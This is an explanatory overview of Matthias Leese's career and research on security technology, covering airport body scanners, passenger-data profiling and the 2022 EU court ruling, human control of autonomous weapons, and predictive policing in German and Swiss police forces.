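# Matthias Leese: career and work on security technology

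## Education and research on airport security in Germany, to 2016

Matthias Leese is a political scientist and Assistant Professor for Technology and Governance at ETH Zurich, a Swiss technical university. He studies how police forces, border agencies and airports use digital technology, and much of his work concerns software that sorts people or places by risk. In 2014 he argued that European discrimination law would be hard to apply to such software, and in 2022 the EU's highest court ruled on the scheme he had used as his example.

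Leese works between critical security studies and science and technology studies (STS). Scholars in critical security studies ask how people come to treat something as a security matter, who gets to decide that, and how the decision affects everyone else. STS scholars study how people make and use science and technology, and how these shape society. An STS scholar studying an airport scanner would also study the guards, the queue, the purchasing rules and the engineers.

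Leese took a B.A. at Freiburg and an M.A. at Hamburg, both in political science, and a Ph.D. in international relations at Tübingen, according to the University of Zurich's profile page *Matthias Leese*. At Tübingen he worked at the IZEW, the university's centre for ethics in the sciences and humanities, and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher until he left for Zurich in 2016. He defended his doctoral thesis, *On security, once more* (2014), on 10 February 2015. The examiners were his supervisor Thomas Diez and Didier Bigo, a central figure in the "Paris School", which studies security through the daily routines of security professionals. The thesis consists of a long theoretical introduction and six papers, five on airports and one on how the EU funds security research.

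Its prelude is unusually frank about money. By the time he wrote it, Leese had worked on four funded projects, two under the EU's research programme and two under a German federal one. The grants paid his rent, spared him teaching and put interview partners in front of him. The price, in his words, is that "you become part of the machine", by which he means the alliance of industry and government that decides which security technologies get developed. He drew two consequences. He made security research itself one of his subjects, and he came to value the awkward position of an ethics institute in projects full of engineers, many of whom, in his experience, saw ethics as a disturbance. (He came back to the problem in a 2021 paper on collaborating with security practitioners.)

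### Body scanners at Hamburg airport

Three of the six papers came out of KRETA, a project on body scanners funded by the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research. The ministry had also funded the development of the scanning technology that Leese was studying. The IZEW's project page *Body Scanners* describes a team of ethicists, social scientists and psychologists who bought their own scanner. They were particularly interested in people with "atypical" bodies, whom the software tends to flag as abnormal and therefore possibly dangerous.

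The German trial of body scanners began at Hamburg airport on 27 September 2010 with two machines. DW reported in *Body scanners* (2010) that critics were already calling them too invasive. The trial ran until 31 July 2011, and KRETA researchers observed the checkpoint during its last months. The Interior Ministry then decided against the scanners, explaining that they caused too many false alarms and pat-downs and were too slow. Members of parliament later cited a press figure of false alarms in 49 per cent of checks.

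Leese wanted to know why the scanners raised so many alarms. Drawing on 25 interviews with airport operators, airlines, the Federal Police, security firms, engineers and manufacturers, he traced the problem to events that began in the United States. In autumn 2008 the American airport security agency released scanner images that showed passengers as if naked. The outcry reached Europe within weeks, and developers in Germany turned to a display that shows only a matchstick figure with the suspicious spot marked on it. This solved the problem of the images, but no human looked at the scans any more, so threats had to be identified by software. The software could detect an object but could not distinguish a weapon from a handkerchief. Because airports cannot risk missing a weapon, the operators set the machines to be sensitive, which increased the number of alarms and slowed the queue. One engineer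 told Leese that automatic image analysis was not possible with current knowledge, and a Federal Police officer said that colleagues who knew the laboratory results had expected the outcome.

Leese interprets this as a failed "securitization", the process by which an issue becomes a security matter that justifies special measures. Scholars had mostly studied that process through political speeches. The speeches about Hamburg covered little beyond error rates, and Leese discovered the privacy dispute that had produced those rates only when he talked to the technicians.

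Later events support half of this. According to the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausbau von Körperscannern an Flughäfen* (2014), scanners went into use at Frankfurt on 23 November 2012 and at Hamburg itself the following March, and by June 2014 there were 14 of them at six airports. Those run by the Federal Police were the same hardware model as in the trial and still used stick figures. The manufacturer had improved the detection software, which the government described as the decisive factor in performance. So Leese was right that the software was the weak point. His larger conclusion, that privacy claims had "effectively foiled" the scanners, held for about fifteen months, and his thesis still described Germany as a country without them when Frankfurt had been using them for well over a year. He did allow that the software would probably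 catch up eventually. By the end of 2017, German airports had 213 scanners and the government intended them to replace metal detectors entirely, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Betrieb von Körperscannern auf deutschen Flughäfen* (2017). In 2025 Frankfurt introduced a model with AI-based detection that passengers simply walk through, according to Dharma's *Frankfurt Airport introduces AI-powered security scanners* (2025).

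Two more of the six papers use the KRETA material. One, written with Anja Koenigseder, is about laughter at the Hamburg scanners, where passengers and staff often joked even though joking at a checkpoint is normally forbidden. Leese and Koenigseder interpret the joking as a way of coping with the embarrassment of exposure. The other paper is about the guards, who start work after 160 hours of training. Private firms employ them under contracts that tend to go to the lowest bidder. The Federal Police test them with hidden objects, and a guard who misses one bears the consequences personally. Leese concludes that the state should do the screening itself. His interviews support his points about pay and blame well, but they do not show that state employees would find more weapons, and one interviewee doubted it.

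### Trusted travellers and privacy by design

The airline industry was meanwhile promoting an approach different from body scanning, which was to sort passengers by risk before they reached the checkpoint so that most could have a lighter search. This requires data. Airlines already hold a lot of it, and passengers supply more by voluntarily joining "trusted traveller" programmes. Members of the programme at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport who wanted it linked to its American counterpart had to provide five years of employment history and biometric data, and pay a fee. In return they got fast lanes, lounges and easier parking.

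Passengers who give up data in return for fewer searches appear to give informed consent, but Leese doubts that they do. They cannot refuse screening and still fly, so they can only choose between giving up more data and facing more searches. People who leave few traces, because they pay in cash or rarely travel, start to look risky just because of that. The police also end up using information that customers gave to companies, which is what Leese means by a blurred line between the two kinds of privacy. He worked from industry concept papers and programme descriptions, and says that only case studies could show the actual effects. One study he cites, written by the consultancy Accenture for the European Commission in 2007, gives a reason to doubt the prediction that trusted travellers would face lighter searches. It pointed out that a trusted traveller might be a sleeper or act under duress,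 and so could not really be searched less.

The paper on privacy by design deals with the machine from the prelude. The Commission's department for enterprise and industry was responsible for EU security research, which had €1.4 billion in the programme that ran to 2013. Early planning documents presented privacy as an obstacle to products that work. This view became harder to express after the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights became binding in 2009. The Commission took up "privacy by design", Ann Cavoukian's concept that engineers can build privacy protection into a product from the start without sacrificing function.

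Leese calls privacy by design a technological fix for a technological fix. Under this principle, engineers should collect as little data as possible, whereas a system that looks for unknown suspects becomes more valuable the more it collects. He adds, from research on data mining, that making records truly anonymous means removing so many attributes that the rest is hardly worth analysing.

Leese's objection is much stronger for profiling, the subject of his best-known paper from these years, than for body scanners. Profiling depends on personal details, whereas a scanner only has to find an object, and software can discard the image of the body. Engineers later managed to combine privacy with detection in scanners, but this does little to weaken his objection to profiling.

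### "The new profiling"

Passenger Name Record (PNR) data are the booking records that airlines keep for their own business, including names, addresses, card numbers, itineraries, baggage, frequent-flyer status and sometimes special meals. In 2011 the European Commission proposed that every member state set up a Passenger Information Unit to receive these records for flights into and out of the EU. A committee of the European Parliament rejected the proposal by 30 votes to 25 in April 2013, and it was still stalled when Leese wrote. Because there was no running EU system to observe, he studied the draft law alongside the literature on data mining.

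The draft let the units compare the records with police databases, check them against "pre-determined criteria", use them to answer requests from other authorities, and analyse them to update the criteria or create new ones. Leese's argument depends on the last of these uses.

In traditional profiling, an expert writes a profile based on a hunch from experience, for instance that couriers on a certain route pay cash and carry no luggage. A computer compares the profile with the bookings, and officers look more closely at the passengers who match. Leese does not defend this practice. Such profiles have cast suspicion on whole minorities, including Muslims after 2001. But the categories are fixed and anyone with access can read them, so a legislator can forbid some of them. The draft forbade decisions based on race, religion, sex and many other grounds.

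Data-driven profiling starts with stored records instead of a hunch. An algorithm searches the records for details that occur together in a telling way, and the combination it finds becomes the profile. The combination can change when new records come in. Leese explains the difference through the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who distinguished power that holds people to a norm set in advance from power that derives the norm from the statistics of a population, so that the norm changes with the data.

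Suppose Vera Lindt, a nurse on her way to a funeral, and Tomas Brandt, a pump salesman, are flying the same route. The software has found that past smugglers on that route tended to book less than three days ahead, change planes at one particular hub and check in a single bag. Lindt and Brandt both fit this pattern, so officers search them. A month later, the bag no longer counts, but a return flight within five days does. Brandt still fits and Lindt does not, and the group she was searched for belonging to no longer exists. None of the criteria used to select her was a protected characteristic.

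Leese argues that cases like hers involve three losses. Nobody, perhaps not even the system's engineers, can trace why it selected a given person. The person cannot see it happen, because she does not know the category exists. Nobody is accountable for the selection. The draft did require an officer to review each match before any action was taken. Leese considers this a weak safeguard, because the officer sees a risk level but not the reasoning behind it, and airport security has to check every flagged pattern anyway, so the officer ends up carrying out what the software indicates.

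Data protection law is hard to apply to data-driven profiling for a related reason. It requires anyone who collects data to state the purpose beforehand and to collect no more than that purpose needs, but in data-driven profiling the purpose emerges only once the algorithm has found something.

The same invented route shows a gap in the argument. Suppose 10,000 people fly it, and 1,000 of them belong to a diaspora community whose members often book late through that hub because it is the cheapest way home. Of the 200 passengers who match the pattern, 140 come from this community. Officers then search 14 per cent of its members and less than 0.7 per cent of everyone else. Lawyers call the unequal effect of a neutral rule indirect discrimination, and EU law prohibits it unless it can be justified. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023), a legal analysis, gives a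 similar example of a profile that includes flights to or from a certain country. The law can therefore apply to a profile that does not name a group. Leese mentions indirect discrimination only in passing and concentrates on patterns that correspond to no real community, which may well be the less common problem.

His argument about proof is stronger. Proof would require someone to count who belongs to the community, but the law the EU passed in 2016 forbids the units to process passenger data in a way that reveals ethnic origin or religion. Lindt's neighbour in the queue might therefore have a valid legal claim without being able to find out.

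Leese took the argument into policy as a contributing author of *How Smart Is "Smart Security"?*, an IZEW report by Baur-Ahrens, Krüger and colleagues (2015). This time American foundations, including Ford and Open Society, provided the funding. The team interviewed eight people from aviation associations, public authorities and civil society, and concluded that risk-based screening seemed to be more about cost than security. They suggested that airports wanting to save money would do better to vary the intensity of searches at random, which requires no personal data. They also wanted an appeals procedure. Eight interviews are enough to show how the industry argues but hardly enough to establish its motives, and the team did not claim that the report was representative.

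### The 2022 ruling on passenger data

The 2016 PNR Directive kept the pre-determined criteria. Leese had assumed that learning algorithms would produce them. Thönnes (2021), a legal scholar writing before the ruling, found the same assumption in research and policy papers generally.

A Belgian case brought the Directive before the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 21 June 2022 the Court upheld it but limited it to what is "strictly necessary", according to its press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022). Civil rights groups had hoped for more; in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi regretted that the Directive had survived at all. Two details of the ruling matter more for Leese's argument than its outcome. The units may compare passengers only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert,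 according to IEU Monitoring's summary. They also may not use machine learning that changes the assessment without human intervention or review. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, an analysis of the judgment, shows that the Court derived this ban from the single word "pre-determined", which excludes criteria that rewrite themselves.

The ruling counts against Leese in one respect. He had expected the law to become inapplicable, but the Court applied it in a way he had not considered, by forbidding profiles to change on their own instead of testing a changing profile for discrimination. The ruling also lends some support to his diagnosis, because the Court would have had less reason to ban self-adjusting systems if it had trusted the ordinary safeguards to work on them.

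It is less clear how much the ban changes. Its wording apparently still allows an analyst to mine old bookings for a pattern, approve it and enter it as a fixed criterion. Lindt would still be searched, and the only difference would be that the rules no longer changed every month.

*The Future of the European Security Architecture* by Brouwer, Guild and colleagues (2023) raises concerns about the humans whom the Court put back in charge. Janneke Gerards argues that officers may now make predictions themselves, based on experience and stereotypes, which is the traditional profiling that Leese started from. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula question the value of human review when thousands of false matches need checking. Evelien Brouwer expects that passengers and courts will still find discrimination hard to detect and prove. Bigo, who was Leese's examiner, and Stefan Salomon trace how a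 commercial record became a security tool. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* adds that the Court overlooked the quality of the underlying data and automation bias, the tendency to go along with what a machine suggests. Leese's paper had already discussed automation bias but largely left out data quality. He worried about groups that algorithms make up, and had much less to say about old prejudices that they pick up from police records.

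None of these critics could examine a working system. Hardly any technical information about the Passenger Information Units' software is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the criteria in use come from an officer's experience or from data mining. The argument of "The new profiling" depends on that distinction. Leese later studied the units.

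## Zurich and the study of technology in international relations, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 Leese joined the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich as a senior researcher. The Center combines research with policy consultancy, trains junior researchers and informs the public about security policy. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Center for Security Studies (CSS) at ETH Zürich* describes it as a bridge between academia and practice. In Tübingen Leese had worried about how close funded research brought him to the people he studied, and his new post kept him at least as close to them.

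Leese edited *Technology and Agency in International Relations* (2019) with Marijn Hoijtink, an assistant professor at VU Amsterdam. Hoijtink had also written about airport security and had won a four-year Dutch grant to study the politics of engineering autonomous weapons. The book has chapters on weapons, drones, satellite images, blockchains, predictive policing and border databases, and ends with an interview with Claudia Aradau, a prominent scholar in critical security studies.

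### Technology as a tool or an outside force

International relations is the study of how states and other actors deal with one another across borders. In their opening chapter, *How (not) to talk about technology* (2019), Leese and Hoijtink complain that the discipline has always considered technology important but has seldom examined it closely. An early example is a 1949 book in which William Ogburn wrote that Britain became the leading power of the nineteenth century partly because it had steam power first. His account leaves out how steam power itself came about.

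Later schools kept the habit. Realists, who see world politics as a struggle between states with no authority above them, treat technology as better equipment, such as a missile with a longer range. Liberals expect communication and transport to tie societies together. Constructivists hold that material things matter only through the meanings people share, so they look for the causes of change in norms and values. Leese and Hoijtink draw on Daniel McCarthy, who found that most of this work assumes either that technology is a neutral tool its owner can use for any purpose, or that it is an outside force that drives society forward or, according to pessimists, harms it. In both cases, scholars treat technology as finished and don't ask who designed it, what the designers could afford or which older systems it had to fit.

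The charge is broad, and Leese and Hoijtink admit that their summary does not do justice to decades of debate. Scholars of strategy have long studied military innovation, but Leese and Hoijtink argue that these scholars, too, mostly see it as a way for states to get more power.

### Agency

They start from the dictionary definition of agency as "action or intervention producing a particular effect". Social scientists have usually added that only humans have it, because only humans can reflect and choose. In the agent-structure debate, scholars of international relations argued about how much agency humans have. Suppose a government doubles its defence budget. This could be explained by the ministers' decision, or by a situation in which the neighbours are arming, there is nobody to call for help, and any other ministers would have done the same. Alexander Wendt proposed in 1987 that actors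 and structures shape each other. In 1999 Patrick Jackson and Daniel Nexon suggested starting with interactions and asking how these turn somebody into an actor.

Leese and Hoijtink take up this last idea, because if agency comes from interaction, there is no obvious reason why only humans should take part. A guard watching forty camera feeds will probably miss an abandoned bag, and software that may spot it cannot clear the platform. Together they can do both, so the ability to act belongs to the sociotechnical system, meaning the technology along with the people, organisations, rules and habits that make it work. Leese and Hoijtink call technologies political agents only in the sense that technologies affect political action, and do not think that machines want anything.

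They are just as sceptical of claims that machines act alone. A whole team on the ground operates a military drone, analysts feed counterterrorism software every day, and security officers have to check the alarms that a surveillance system raises. This part of the argument describes the machines of 2019, and it weakens wherever machines come to need less supervision.

Alex Edney-Browne's chapter on the American drone programme shows what the approach adds. Edney-Browne asks how seeing through a drone affects the people who operate it, a question that gets missed if the drone is treated as a neutral tool and judged only on its range and accuracy. She argues that cameras and sensors change how a crew perceives a situation, and that people who appear on a screen only as outlines or data points may come to seem less human. Operators also tend to find what they already expect, and the technology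 makes them feel that they see everything. An investigator looking into a strike on the wrong person could therefore find nothing wrong with the camera or the pilot. The mistake may lie in how a confident crew reads a blurred outline, and better training or a different display might do more than a sharper camera to prevent the next one.

### Human control of weapons

Leese's own chapter, "Configuring warfare", is about weapons that can find and attack targets by themselves. Diplomats have debated them at the United Nations in Geneva, and much of the debate is about "meaningful human control". The Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control, anyway* explains the phrase as preserving human judgement and input when armed forces use autonomous systems. Almost everyone favours it, but Leese argues that this agreement covers very different arrangements, and that the differences affect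 who is attacked.

Leese takes the term "configuration" from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who uses it for a particular way that people and machines share or divide tasks. Engineers rank such arrangements by level of automation. In a 2020 review of *Technology and Agency in International Relations* for E-International Relations, Bruno Maciel Santos lists the steps that matter for weapons, each of which makes a shot more likely. A system may identify a hostile tank and advise the operator, ask for consent before it fires, fire unless the operator vetoes the shot, or fire without allowing a veto.

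The difference between consent and veto matters when the operator is too slow to decide. Suppose a system reports 100 targets and the operator does not decide in time on ten of them. A system that needs consent will not fire at those ten, while one that fires unless stopped will fire at all of them. A defence ministry could say of either design that a human is in control. Leese had already called the officer who reviews a passenger match a weak safeguard, and the weapons chapter helps to explain why such safeguards vary so much. He also points out that talk of human control presupposes a clear boundary between human and computer and helps to create it.

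The law of armed conflict gives little help in choosing between the designs because, as the Modern War Institute notes, it does not explicitly require human control. Policymakers have not settled the matter either. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) observes that most policy proposals still rely heavily on meaningful human control or appropriate human judgement, and calls for a careful taxonomy of the ways people can exercise it. Leese made much the same point in 2019.

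### Reviews and the problem of responsibility

A review on a Utrecht University website is wholly favourable. The reviewer agrees that the old theories cannot account for machines that assist people, and thinks the editors were wise to look outside their discipline. Santos also praises the book for connecting international relations with STS and expects its case studies to be useful in policy debates, but he has several objections.

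One of Santos's criticisms is that most contributors pay too little attention to how decisions get made, such as the role of office procedures, the beliefs of key individuals and quarrels between interest groups. Santos was himself researching foreign policy decisions and individual learning, according to E-International Relations' *Author profile*, so the gap was close to his own work. The criticism is fair by the editors' own standard, since they had asked for the politics that go into a technology. It is less fair to two chapters. Mareile Kaufmann interviewed police staff and programmers to follow crime-forecasting algorithms from first idea to retirement, and Georgios Glouftsios traced the EU's visa database through feasibility studies, negotiations and redrafts.

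Santos also questions whether machines act or merely function, an issue he says the editors acknowledge but do not explore in depth. Their definition lets them avoid it, but if affecting politics is enough to make something a political agent, then a landslide that blocks a border road is one too.

His most serious objection concerns responsibility. He writes that machines do what people designed them to do, so once agency is treated as a joint product of people and things, it becomes hard to say where the human part ends and who must answer for the result. The danger is visible in the editors' own chapter, which retells the philosopher Jane Bennett's account of the 2003 blackout that cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, some of them for four days. Generators dropped out, a brush fire burnt a transmission line, wires touched trees, and the remaining lines overloaded.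 The editors write that one thing led to another, and they mean "thing" literally. But wires touch trees where nobody has cut the trees back, which is somebody's job, and an account that attributes the blackout to things could help a power company avoid blame.

Leese and Hoijtink raise this problem on their first page, and later concede that legal and ethical categories become harder to apply once agency no longer depends on intention. Their text supports a partial answer. They deny that machines have consciousness or free will, so a machine can contribute to a death without taking over any of the blame. Tracing the interactions also tends to identify more of the people involved, such as the drone's ground team or the analysts who supply the data, some of whom would otherwise be overlooked. Aradau adds in the interview that scholars who treat people and things alike in their analysis should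 still ask who has power over whom.

This answers the worry that the humans will disappear from view, but it does not explain how a court should divide the blame among the dozen people involved. The editors ask where responsibility must lie when a system does something its operator could not have done, and they leave the question open. *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages*, a later article on autonomous weapons, raises the same question for cases where agency is distributed.

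### Taking stock in 2021

Leese reviewed the wider debate in a German journal article, *Die Sache mit der Technologie* (roughly, "the matter of technology", 2021). He finds three trends since the early 2000s: scholars criticise the old view of technology as an external factor, they borrow concepts from STS, and more of them do fieldwork. One of his examples is work by Glouftsios on eu-LISA, the agency that maintains the EU's border and migration databases. The Schengen states depend on this maintenance every day to exchange information, although it looks like a job for technicians and goes unnoticed until something breaks.

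He also describes a compromise that the book had not pursued. Geoffrey Herrera had suggested in 2003 that the right theory depends on the age of the technology. Politics shapes a technology while engineers are still designing it, but once institutions have adopted it, the technology limits what politics can do. On this view, people who treat technology as an outside force are wrong about its origins but roughly right about how it works after adoption.

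Leese does not yet see a coherent research programme in the new approach. Critics doubt that STS, with its close studies of single laboratories or offices, can explain much about the international system. Its ideas have spread most easily among scholars who were already open to them. Leese thinks realists may well resist the approach, as some resisted attempts to widen the concept of security in the 1990s.

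### Working with security practitioners

Fieldwork is also difficult because manufacturers guard their trade secrets, public authorities cite security to keep researchers out, and researchers who do get in may end up serving their hosts' agenda. Leese had addressed this last problem in *Science, technology, security* (2020), written with Sam Weiss Evans of Harvard and Dagmar Rychnovská of the Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna. Some critical scholars think that nobody should collaborate with security agencies, and governments have at times used peace researchers' knowledge of conflicts to reinforce existing power structures. Evans, Leese and Rychnovská nevertheless recommend cautious collaboration and describe three approaches from their own experience.

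Rychnovská worked as an outside commentator. Many Czech politicians and security experts described online disinformation as a war waged by Russia. With one co-author she mapped who counted as an expert on this war, and with another she wrote a commentary criticizing the military language. A major liberal newspaper rejected the commentary, and when a small left-wing magazine published it, critics called the two writers useful idiots. A senior diplomat remarked that the map of experts might interest Russian intelligence. An outsider is free to say unpopular things, but practitioners can easily dismiss her as ignorant or as working for the enemy. Rychnovská and her co-authors then held a public seminar with diplomats, security professionals and journalists. Over time other experts also began to question the talk of war, but she was still close to leaving the debate.

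Leese was an ethnographer, someone who studies a group by spending time with it. For *Criminal Futures*, his book with Simon Egbert, he followed German and Swiss police forces as they tried out predictive policing, which uses data analysis to estimate where crime is likely and to direct police work accordingly. The two researchers had planned to keep their distance so that they could still criticise what they saw, but the police began asking them for advice. A presentation at one department turned into a three-hour conversation, and one of the researchers was invited to contribute to a national strategy on artificial intelligence for the police. Evans and colleagues attribute this openness to the trust that had built up and to timing, since the software was new and the forces were still unsure how to use it. They warn other researchers not to count on the same openness.

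The police wanted to hear about ethics, privacy and social justice, and were much less interested in the researchers' findings about the technology and the organisation. The paper presents this as an opportunity. It could equally be a warning, because a police force can find it convenient to consult critics on ethics while keeping the technical decisions to itself. The paper names no decision that a police force changed after listening to the researchers.

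Evans became an inside adviser. Since 2012 he had worked as a judge and committee member for iGEM, an international competition in which more than 6,000 students engineer living organisms. After a team from Minnesota tried to build a gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a whole wild population, he helped draft what the paper calls the world's first policy on gene drives. This is the most tangible result of the three, but it came from a student competition, where changing the rules is far easier than in a police force or a ministry. An insider also risks strengthening the ideas he joined to question, and Evans writes that heated arguments over the competition's values made him wonder whether to stay.

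Evans and colleagues decline to measure success by changes in policy or behaviour. They think it can be enough to get practitioners to reflect on their work, or to create an opportunity to discuss a problem differently. This is understandable in a field where researchers have little power. But by this standard, a police force that listens for three hours and then carries on as before could count as a success, and they offer no way to distinguish such a case from the co-option they warn about.

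## Predictive policing research with Simon Egbert, 2017 to 2024

Leese met Simon Egbert, a sociologist and criminologist, at a workshop in Freiburg in March 2017. Both had recently begun to study predictive policing, and they presented very similar research outlines. They had also interviewed some of the same police officers and software developers. They merged the two projects and worked mostly by weekly video call. They finished the manuscript of their book, *Criminal Futures* (Egbert and Leese, 2021), at home during the pandemic in May 2020.

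Most earlier research concentrated on algorithms and on the United States, where some police forces score individuals by risk. Egbert and Leese wanted to know what happened inside police stations. Between 2016 and 2019 they studied 11 police departments, seven in Germany and four in Switzerland. They conducted 62 interviews, wrote 40 sets of field notes and collected 378 documents. Their interviewees included senior officers, analysts, patrol officers and programmers. They also sat beside analysts at work and attended a meeting where police from three countries gave feedback to the manufacturer of one program. Because they had promised anonymity, readers often cannot tell which force a statement comes from. They warn that police forces differ too much for their findings to generalise easily.

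### From burglary data to patrols

The manufacturer was the German company IfmPt, and the program was PRECOBS (Pre Crime Observation System), which six of the 11 departments used at some point. PRECOBS forecasts where burglars may strike and processes no data about individuals. It relies on the criminological idea of the "near repeat", which is that a professional burglar who has found a profitable neighbourhood often strikes there again within days and then moves on before the police can react. The software checks each new burglary for signs of a professional, using little more than the time, the method, the stolen goods, the type of housing and the address. If it finds them, it predicts a follow-up burglary and issues an alert for the surrounding area.

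Egbert and Leese describe a Monday morning at a Swiss police station in the summer of 2016. An officer loads the weekend's burglaries from across the city into a laptop, runs PRECOBS and receives alerts for the next 72 hours. He checks the data behind each alert and rejects one because the break-in looks like the result of relationship trouble. For each of the others, he writes a short memo with a colour-coded map and recommended measures. The memos go to central planning and then to local stations, and patrols watch the marked areas more closely, perhaps stopping cars or checking people.

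The book's main idea is that predictive policing is a chain that runs from crime data through analysis and maps to patrols, then back to the data, because patrols affect both what criminals do and what the police record. Egbert and Leese use the STS term "translation" for the work of getting a result from one part of the police to the next, and they show that people adapt the result at every step.

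An officer at the crime scene has to choose an offence code from a long list, and one who cannot remember the code for burglary may enter the one for larceny. One analyst said he then had to read the written description to see whether someone had kicked in a door or a brother had just smashed a piggy bank. Police often learn other details, such as what the burglar took, days later, when the series of burglaries may already be over. They therefore have to choose between an early forecast from poor data and a better one that may come too late. Leese returned to the topic of police report writing in a 2025 article.

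Analysts also adapt the forecasts to the number of patrol cars. One had twenty active alerts at once, could not staff them all and picked some at random. Another tightened the software's criteria when it produced too many alerts and loosened them when it produced few. Departments then had to rely on memos and maps to persuade patrol officers to follow the forecasts, because they had almost no way to monitor where the officers went. In busy districts, officers spent whole shifts driving from one call to the next, so even a correct forecast could have no effect.

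### Operators and automation

Every department in the study required a person to approve each alert before it went to the patrols, although the software could have sent alerts directly. Engineers call this arrangement a human in the loop. In the terms of Leese's chapter on weapons, it is control by consent rather than by veto.

They did so mainly because they distrusted their own data. Human operators could often tell, as PRECOBS could not, that a burgled flat had been empty for four weeks and the intruder probably wanted a place to sleep, or that a burglar who took only a television might be a former partner.

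Senior officers told operators they were free to reject alerts. Even so, some operators thought it safer to accept a doubtful alert than to have to justify a rejection after another burglary. Under the official guidance, they were to reject an alert only if they knew something that clearly contradicted it. Many of their objections were gut feelings, which are hard to defend against a calculation. One department therefore required operators to discuss every decision with a second person, and another gave its operators a checklist with questions such as whether the burglar had broken into living space or only a garage.

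Leese had been pessimistic about such reviews in "The new profiling", and experiments on automation bias support him, since they show people following a machine even against their own judgement. But while some of the departments accepted up to 80 per cent of their alerts, others accepted only about half, so operators there were not simply approving whatever the software produced. This may be because PRECOBS operators, unlike the officers who were to check passenger matches, could open the burglary file and ask a colleague about it.

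The acceptance rates do not show whether operators rejected the right alerts. A department could check this fairly easily, because areas whose alerts are rejected get no extra patrols. If burglars returned to those areas as often as to others for which PRECOBS had issued alerts, the operators' judgement would add nothing to the software's predictions.

### Did the software reduce burglary?

Police departments reported that burglary fell by 10, 30 and 40 per cent after they introduced predictive software. But burglary had been falling across the region since about 2014 or 2015, including in places that did not use it.

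Even a single arrest is hard to attribute to the software. One officer gave the example of a neighbour who hears a break-in during an alert and calls the police. A patrol catches the burglar, but officers would have come without the alert too, perhaps 30 seconds later.

The closest thing to an experiment happened by accident in autumn 2015, when one city sent the officers who usually patrolled the alert areas to help with the arrival of refugees. PRECOBS went on producing alerts, and according to a senior officer every one of them came true. Egbert and Leese treat this as an anecdote. They also argue that the police should not deliberately leave some neighbourhoods less protected to run a proper trial. But a trial would not have required less protection, because the analyst with twenty alerts was already choosing at random which areas went without extra patrols. The department could have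 had a control group by drawing lots and keeping records.

Most police evaluations used a broader definition of success. The state police of North Rhine-Westphalia judged their own program, SKALA, by six criteria. Only one concerned burglary and clearance figures, and another was whether the software had calculated and displayed risks for all the neighbourhoods involved. In Lower Saxony, evaluators could not prove that the PreMAP program had any direct effect on crime, but they praised it for improving communication between units. Egbert and Leese take such gains seriously, since a forecast can help prevent crime only if it reaches patrols. But a force could also improve its communication without forecasting crime.

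Baden-Württemberg stopped using PRECOBS in 2019. One of the main political criticisms there was that burglary had fallen too far to judge the quality of the forecasts, although police elsewhere had presented similar falls as a success.

### Harms and patterns

The makers of place-based software and some police representatives dismissed concerns about civil liberties because the software used no personal data. But patrol officers still have to decide whom to stop. Officers told Egbert and Leese that they were more attentive in risk areas and checked more people who did not seem to fit the neighbourhood. They openly said they regarded people who looked Eastern European, or whose cars had Eastern European number plates, as potential burglars. Egbert and Leese point out that there is no evidence that such people commit a disproportionate share of burglaries. Checking them more often will still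 produce more arrests among them, which seem to confirm the suspicion.

This differs from Leese's concern in 2014 about invented groups. PRECOBS had no category for ethnicity. The officers brought in a familiar prejudice, and the forecast gave them a seemingly objective reason to act on it.

Critics of predictive policing often warn of a feedback loop in which police find and record crime where they patrol, then send more patrols there. Egbert and Leese consider burglary less vulnerable to this because most victims report it themselves, if only to claim insurance. Drug dealing usually enters the records only when an officer discovers it, so a forecast of drug dealing could largely predict where the police will patrol.

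Egbert and Leese also wrote "Predictive Policing and the Politics of Patterns" (2019) with Mareile Kaufmann, a contributor to Leese's 2019 book. The article won that year's Radzinowicz Prize for its contribution to criminology. Kaufmann, Egbert and Leese argue that pattern recognition is central to predictive policing, and that this limits what police can learn from it, because software cannot capture anything that does not form a pattern in the data. PRECOBS, for example, is designed to detect rational professionals who weigh profit against risk. Somebody who breaks in once, out of anger or need, does not fit that profile, and a list of dates and addresses does not show why people become burglars. White-collar crime is also hard to forecast from patterns, so a force that relies heavily on such software may neglect it.

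### Artificial intelligence and the AI Act

Egbert and Leese found little "artificial intelligence" in everyday crime prediction, despite what politicians and software companies said. PRECOBS followed fixed rules and did not learn. It mainly sped up work that analysts had previously done by hand.

This was true of most of what they observed but was already becoming outdated when the book appeared. SKALA's developers were using machine learning, and IfmPt had launched a new version of PRECOBS in 2019, designed to use weather and social data, analyse written reports and cover offences from pickpocketing to car theft. Since 2018 the police in Hesse had also been running hessenDATA, a platform based on the American company Palantir's Gotham program, which lets officers search and combine many databases at once. Björn Karlsson's thesis *The Digital Leviathan* examines POL-INTEL, a Danish police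 platform also based on Gotham. Combining records is different from predicting crime, but it brings back the personal data that PRECOBS did not use. In 2026 the finding still describes the early burglary software well, but it does not describe police technology in general well.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts. The Act classifies other tools for assessing a person's risk of offending as high-risk, so police will have to meet requirements such as human oversight.

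The ban would have changed very little at the stations that Egbert and Leese visited, because forecasts about places generally fall outside it. The first version of PRECOBS might not count as AI under the Act, which does not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Switzerland is not in the EU, so the ban does not bind Swiss police.

### Why police gave up commercial software

Leese continued the research until 2022, by which time it covered 12 departments and 69 interviews. Six departments had started with commercial software, and four of these had given it up. The other six had built their own from the start. *Staying in control of technology* (Leese, 2024) examines how the police justified these decisions and identifies three concerns.

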